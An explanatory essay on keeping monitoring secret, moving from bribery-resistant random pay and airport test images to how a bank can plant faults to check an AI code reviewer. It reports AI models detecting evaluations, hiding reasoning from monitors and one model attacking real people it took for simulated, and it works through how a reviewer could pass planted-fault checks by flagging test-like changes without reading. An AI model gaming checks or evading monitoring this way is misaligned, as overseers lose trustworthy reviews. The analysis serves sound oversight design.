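Keeping monitors' pay secret can also make bribery harder. In *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017), the principal sets each monitor's wage at random and reveals it only to that monitor. Monitors lose the wage if the principal catches them lying, so a well-paid monitor demands a larger bribe, and the worker doesn't know how much to offer.

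Suppose a writer gains 5 points from careless work but loses 10 if the reviewer reports it, and the bank discovers half of all false reports. A reviewer with a bonus of 10 loses 5 on average by lying, so a bribe has to be at least 5, which is the writer's whole gain. If the writer knows the bonus, no bonus below 10 will deter carelessness.

Now suppose the bonus is either 0 or 10, with equal chances, and only the reviewer knows which. A tiny bribe works half the time, but the writer loses 10 the other half, so the writer gains nothing on average (5 − 0.5 × 10). A bribe of 5 always works but leaves no profit. Careless work is no longer profitable, even though the average bonus has fallen from 10 to 5. With many possible bonuses, the average could fall to about 3.1. Ortner and Chassang likewise find that random pay can save more than 50% in their simplest case.

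Random pay can be counterproductive. Monitors may already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, so the worker may be unsure what to offer even without it. Whether extra randomness helps depends on how that dislike varies between monitors. The scheme also fails if a monitor can prove its pay to the worker, as an employee could by showing a payslip.

As with complaints, the total number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of carelessness, so Ortner and Chassang recommend comparing how often monitors with different secret wages report misconduct under the same scheme.

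### Airport screeners and rare targets

Rahman notes that secret contracts are already common. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its airport screeners covertly, and police send young people into bars to see whether the staff ask for identification.

Airports also use threat image projection, in which software inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that the threat was fake. This fits most of Rahman's conditions well, because the software records which threats are fake, the test takes place during ordinary work, and the bag's owner doesn't know about the test and so can't reveal it.

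Screeners may need such images even if they never shirk, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Participants gave up searching sooner when targets were rare. Planting targets makes them more common, so it could improve an honest screener's work as well as expose a lazy screener.

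They also make the measured detection rate harder to interpret. A screener who sees many projected bombs may search better than one who sees none, so the rate on test days can overstate the rate on days without tests. If the projected images had a recognisable look, screeners could learn to spot that instead of the weapon.

### Probes that look like ordinary work

Designers can sometimes build a system so that its monitors can't tell when they are monitoring. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which many computers run parts of a language model for customers and verify one another's results. A computer receives the same kind of message for both tasks, so it can't choose to behave honestly in only one of them.

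The network checks its verifiers without planting errors. Each verifier recomputes the model's intermediate numbers and commits to them before a random draw selects a few for comparison. If the selected numbers differ from the originals by more than a small tolerance, the verifier loses part of its deposit. A lazy verifier can't prepare for the draw because it doesn't know which numbers it will have to show. Wang and colleagues estimate that verification costs about 1% as much as producing the answer, since the verifier already has the finished text and can process it all at once.

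This disguise works because serving and verifying involve the same kind of computation. The bank has no such guarantee, because a planted fault may be cruder than a real one or look out of place in otherwise careful code, and an AI reviewer may be good at noticing that.

### AI monitors that suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

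For Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript for the model's awareness of being tested. The judge connected this awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

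Suspecting a test may not by itself change behaviour much. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

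This suggests that it matters more for the bank to hide what kind of fault it plants than to hide that it plants faults at all. A reviewer that knows only that some faults are planted still has to read everything, while one that knows the bank removes withdrawal limits can check only for missing limits. The evidence is indirect, because Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to warnings and obstacles, not how carefully they review other agents' work.

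Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons.

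A reviewer that suspects everything is no threat to Rahman's contract, since it still can't tell which changes contain planted faults. The contract fails when the reviewer suspects tests *more often* than ordinary work. Suppose the bank plants faults in 1% of changes, and 96% of those changes look like tests to the reviewer. (The figure is borrowed from AISI's test for illustration, because nobody has published one for code review.) The reviewer could flag every change that looks like a test and approve the rest, without reading any of them. Careful reading earns 1 point per change after effort, so the result depends on how many ordinary changes also look like tests:

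| Ordinary changes that look like tests | Points per change without reading | Reward per catch needed to make reading everything worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.46 | About 1,240 |
| 5% | 1.91 | About 2,350 |

In the last row, the reviewer catches 96% of the planted faults without reading anything, so the bank would probably think it excellent. But it flags only 5% of real faults if those look like tests no more often than other ordinary changes do. The required reward is so high because only about one in 2,350 of the changes that don't look like tests contains a planted fault.

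The published figures on suspicion come from tests. To complete this calculation, an operator also needs to know how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal that rate. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when told to, and OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

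The bank could measure recognition more directly by asking copies of its reviewer to sort planted faults from real past ones. If the copies do no better than chance, the planted faults are probably well disguised, though a model might hide its ability. A separate program trained only to tell the two kinds apart would have no reason to do so. If that program succeeds, the bank can see which features distinguish the planted faults and make new ones more realistic.
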